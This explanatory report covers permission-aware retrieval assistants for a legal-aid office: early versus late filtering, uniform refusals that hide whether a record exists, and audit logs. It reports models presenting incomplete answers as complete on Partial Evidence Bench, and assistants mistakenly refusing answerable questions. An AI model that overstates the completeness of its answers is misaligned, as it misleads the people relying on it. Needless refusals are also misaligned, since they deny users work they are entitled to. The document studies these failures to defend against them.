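*Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) has 72 tasks that test whether a system recognizes when it can't read documents it needs. In one, a reviewer asks whether a company purchase should go ahead. The documents the reviewer may read support proceeding with caution, but a restricted annex describes an uninsured liability that should block the deal. A simple program that answered from the visible documents without a warning presented an incomplete answer as complete in every task where something important was hidden.

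Language models did better. On the purchase tasks, Claude Haiku wrongly presented its answer as complete in six of the 21 incomplete cases (28.6%), GPT-4o in one (4.8%), and three other models in none. The models are old by now, and the test helped them, since one visible document in the purchase example stated that restricted material had been left out. A real filter usually gives no such hint, so the office should not expect its assistant to do as well without one.

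The timing of the filter also matters. If the system picks the five best passages and then removes four restricted ones, the user gets only one, even if the corpus holds other useful passages the user is allowed to read. The filter has then caused a retrieval miss. A user who sees one result instead of five could also guess that something was removed.

Filtering before ranking avoids both problems. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), a search without permission checks put forbidden items into 82% of 100,000 prompts. The two systems that checked permissions before ranking put none into any prompt. They also found more of the permitted evidence, presumably because forbidden items no longer took up places in the results. Filtering after ranking did equally well in that test, but only because the search always fetched enough spare results.

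*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protections for retrieval systems, likewise concludes that late checks are far riskier than early ones. It cites a system in which moving the check into the database cut leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. Early checks depend on correct labels, and the survey reports that some defenses remain vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels are wrong. The vectors also need protection, since *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites evidence that someone who has a passage's vector can reconstruct most of its text.

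The office should not rely on the model to keep a secret it has been shown. In *MemArena*, only 0.7% of the 4,202 replies that withheld a protected fact were refusals on policy grounds.

### When admitting that a document exists reveals too much

Tallam wants the reply to identify the restricted area, the missing evidence and the conclusions it affects. That is the most useful reply for a reviewer who can request access. But in *Stored Is Not Supported*, He and Yu (2026) treat "I have records that you are not authorized to view" as a leak, because it confirms that the records exist. If someone asks the legal-aid assistant about a neighbor's eviction file, such a reply reveals that the neighbor has one. *E-MIA* (2026) makes the same point about internal policies and business records, whose mere presence in a corpus can be sensitive.

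He and Yu propose that the system distinguish internally between facts it has no record of, records it can't open and records it must withhold. Where the policy requires secrecy, the user gets the same reply for all three. In 24 test cases they wrote by hand, a program following these rules blocked all 19 unsafe statements and kept all five legitimate ones. The test didn't use a language model, so it checked only the rules and not a working assistant.

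The office can use both approaches by marking each class of file according to whether its existence may be disclosed. For files whose existence may be disclosed, such as the managers' guidance on fees, the assistant names the restricted class and the person who grants access. For client files, it gives the uniform reply. So that legitimate users know whom to ask, that reply can always end with the same sentence: "Some files are restricted, and the duty manager can check whether one is relevant."

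Clarifying questions can also reveal restricted information. If a caseworker types a surname and the assistant asks which of three tenants they mean, it has disclosed three clients. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) therefore requires a permission check before the system displays any list of candidates. The same check has to cover questions that mix permitted and restricted data, so that the assistant answers only the permitted part.

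The office can test this by asking about a restricted file and then about one that doesn't exist. *AuthProbe* (2026) automates the comparison for recruitment software and reports a fault if the two responses differ. Testing an assistant requires a broader comparison that includes the wording, the number of sources listed and the response time.

### Using the log of refusals

A uniform reply hides the reason for a refusal from the user, so the log has to record it. *AGL-1* (2026) proposes logging the query, the user's identity, the permission decision, the sources and their versions, and a code for why the system allowed, denied or redacted them for every retrieval. The office should add the detector's score and the reason for declining, and should restrict access to the log because it reveals what people asked and which secret files exist.

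The AskALCF team used such a log to separate missing documents from failed searches. For each reply, their pipeline checks whether the retrieved passages were sufficient and, if not, whether a much wider search finds the answer in the corpus. If the wider search finds it, the case goes to the search team; otherwise it goes to the documentation team. After the researchers improved the pipeline, the share of 2,174 replies that it could neither assign a cause nor mark as clean fell from 41.4% to 14.2%. Its diagnoses matched the experts' on 40 of 52 replies that weren't used in development, up from 35.

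Because 12 of 52 diagnoses were still wrong, a person should check each case before the office spends money on it. In an early pilot of 97 replies, the pipeline wrongly reported missing documentation ten times. An office that trusted such reports might buy a document it already has. Diagnoses also changed for 16% of replies between two identical runs, only because the runs reworded the searches differently. The team fixed this by saving the rewordings and reusing them.

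Each month, a caseworker should check a random sample of refusals by searching for the source more thoroughly than the assistant did. If 12 of 50 are mistaken, the rate is 24%, with a 95% interval from about 14% to 37%. The office needs a larger sample of answers, because unsupported answers are rarer than mistaken refusals and the log doesn't identify them. Checking 100 answers a month gives 300 a quarter, enough to recompute the bound. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a model that grades answers with a certified error rate and abstains when unsure, which could reduce the caseworker's load.

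To decide what to acquire, the office groups the confirmed gaps by missing document and counts the distinct questions behind each. Jiang and colleagues found that raw counts understate documentation gaps, because people repeat other kinds of question more often. The office then weighs the count and the harm of not having the document against the cost of getting it. Twenty questions a month about unreported orders would justify a standing request to the court, but twenty about sealed files would not, because the court won't release them. Nobody has yet shown that the whole cycle works. When the AskALCF paper appeared, none of its proposed documentation changes had gone into the live corpus.

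The count can also mislead over time. Once caseworkers learn that the assistant can't answer questions about unreported orders, they will stop asking, and the log will record fewer questions about documents they still need. If the office adds the orders, fewer questions will lack a source, so a larger share of refusals will be mistaken and the office will have to set the threshold again.
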